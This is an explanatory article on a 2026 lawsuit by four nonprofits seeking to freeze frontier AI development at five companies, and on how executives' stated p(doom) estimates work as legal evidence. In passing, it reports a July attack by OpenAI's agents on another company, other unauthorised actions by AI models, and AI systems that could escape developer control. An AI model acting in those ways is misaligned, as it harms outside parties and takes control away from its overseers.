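On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked the court to act where legislatures had not. They complain that no other industry is allowed to treat "its own development of unsafe products", including ones that could kill everyone, as inevitable.

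The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful: letting AI systems recursively improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with the public's health or use of property.

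A private group can generally sue under this law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. They cite the July attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, and other unauthorised actions by AI models that were discovered later, as evidence that the harm has already begun. The suit therefore doesn't depend entirely on a prediction of extinction.

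The plaintiffs want the court to forbid the companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. They also want it to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI. One order would bind all five groups, so none could lose customers to the others by obeying it. It would not bind Chinese companies or a new American company that the plaintiffs hadn't sued. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means, which is difficult when OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief scientists are still discussing how to measure it.

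By 13 November no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. There appears to have been no ruling by early December either. The legal news service *Law360* had already examined whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, and the lawyers it quoted advised caution.

If a chief executive shouldn't choose a level of risk for humanity, it isn't obvious that a judge in San Francisco should do so at the request of four unelected groups. The judge at least has no financial stake in the outcome and would be applying a law that elected legislators could change. But stopping frontier AI is a bigger decision than most legislators had in mind when they prohibited unfair competition, so a court could reasonably leave it to them.

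Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The lawsuit supports Amodei's point that competitors need the government's help to coordinate.

### A stated probability as evidence of knowledge

The plaintiffs build much of their case on the leaders' own words, quoting Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, Amodei's 25%, and Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". In much of American law, a company is more culpable if it knew about a danger than if it could not reasonably have foreseen it. Knowledge can matter directly in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court required proof that three companies had known lead paint was hazardous when they promoted it for use inside homes, and it largely upheld the ruling against them.

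Public statements are especially useful to plaintiffs, who can quote them before seeing any internal documents. In its June lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office says it has personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else on "information and belief". The state wants to hold Altman personally liable and accuses him of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". A chief executive who had publicly given a high probability of disaster would find it hard to answer such a charge by saying he hadn't known of the risk.

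A p(doom) is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei's 25% covers AI worldwide, not just Anthropic's products, and Altman's remark may have been a joke. Neither statement describes a known defect that the company failed to fix.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a narrower claim. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the July attack was therefore foreseeable. The state dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction fantasy. Proof of what OpenAI knew about those models and that environment, if the state can provide it, would probably be more useful to a court than any executive's estimate of the odds of extinction.

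Leaders could protect themselves from lawsuits by saying less. Ibrahim's "not zero" gives a plaintiff much less to quote than Amodei's 25%, and a company's lawyers might advise everyone to follow her example. They might also discourage employees from writing down their estimates internally, which would be worse, because people inside the company need those estimates to decide when to stop. No good public evidence yet shows that lawsuits have had either effect. In September, three months after Florida sued him, Altman said he didn't see how anyone could arrive at 10%, but he had already been avoiding percentages for years.

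The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit also sued Google and Meta, even though those companies had avoided giving percentages. They quoted a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Zuckerberg's concerns about keeping control of superintelligence. Securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose the danger, since investors can sue a company that leaves a serious known risk out of its prospectus. Anthropic published its warning about insurance on 10 November, and the nonprofits quoted it against the company two days later. A leader who tried to escape liability by claiming he had exaggerated the danger could be accused of misleading the public.

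Lawmakers could make honesty less legally risky for AI companies without excusing their conduct. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for what they report. A similar rule could require AI companies to give a regulator their estimates of catastrophic risk while preventing plaintiffs from using those estimates as proof of fault. The regulator would then know the companies' estimates when it set the limit.
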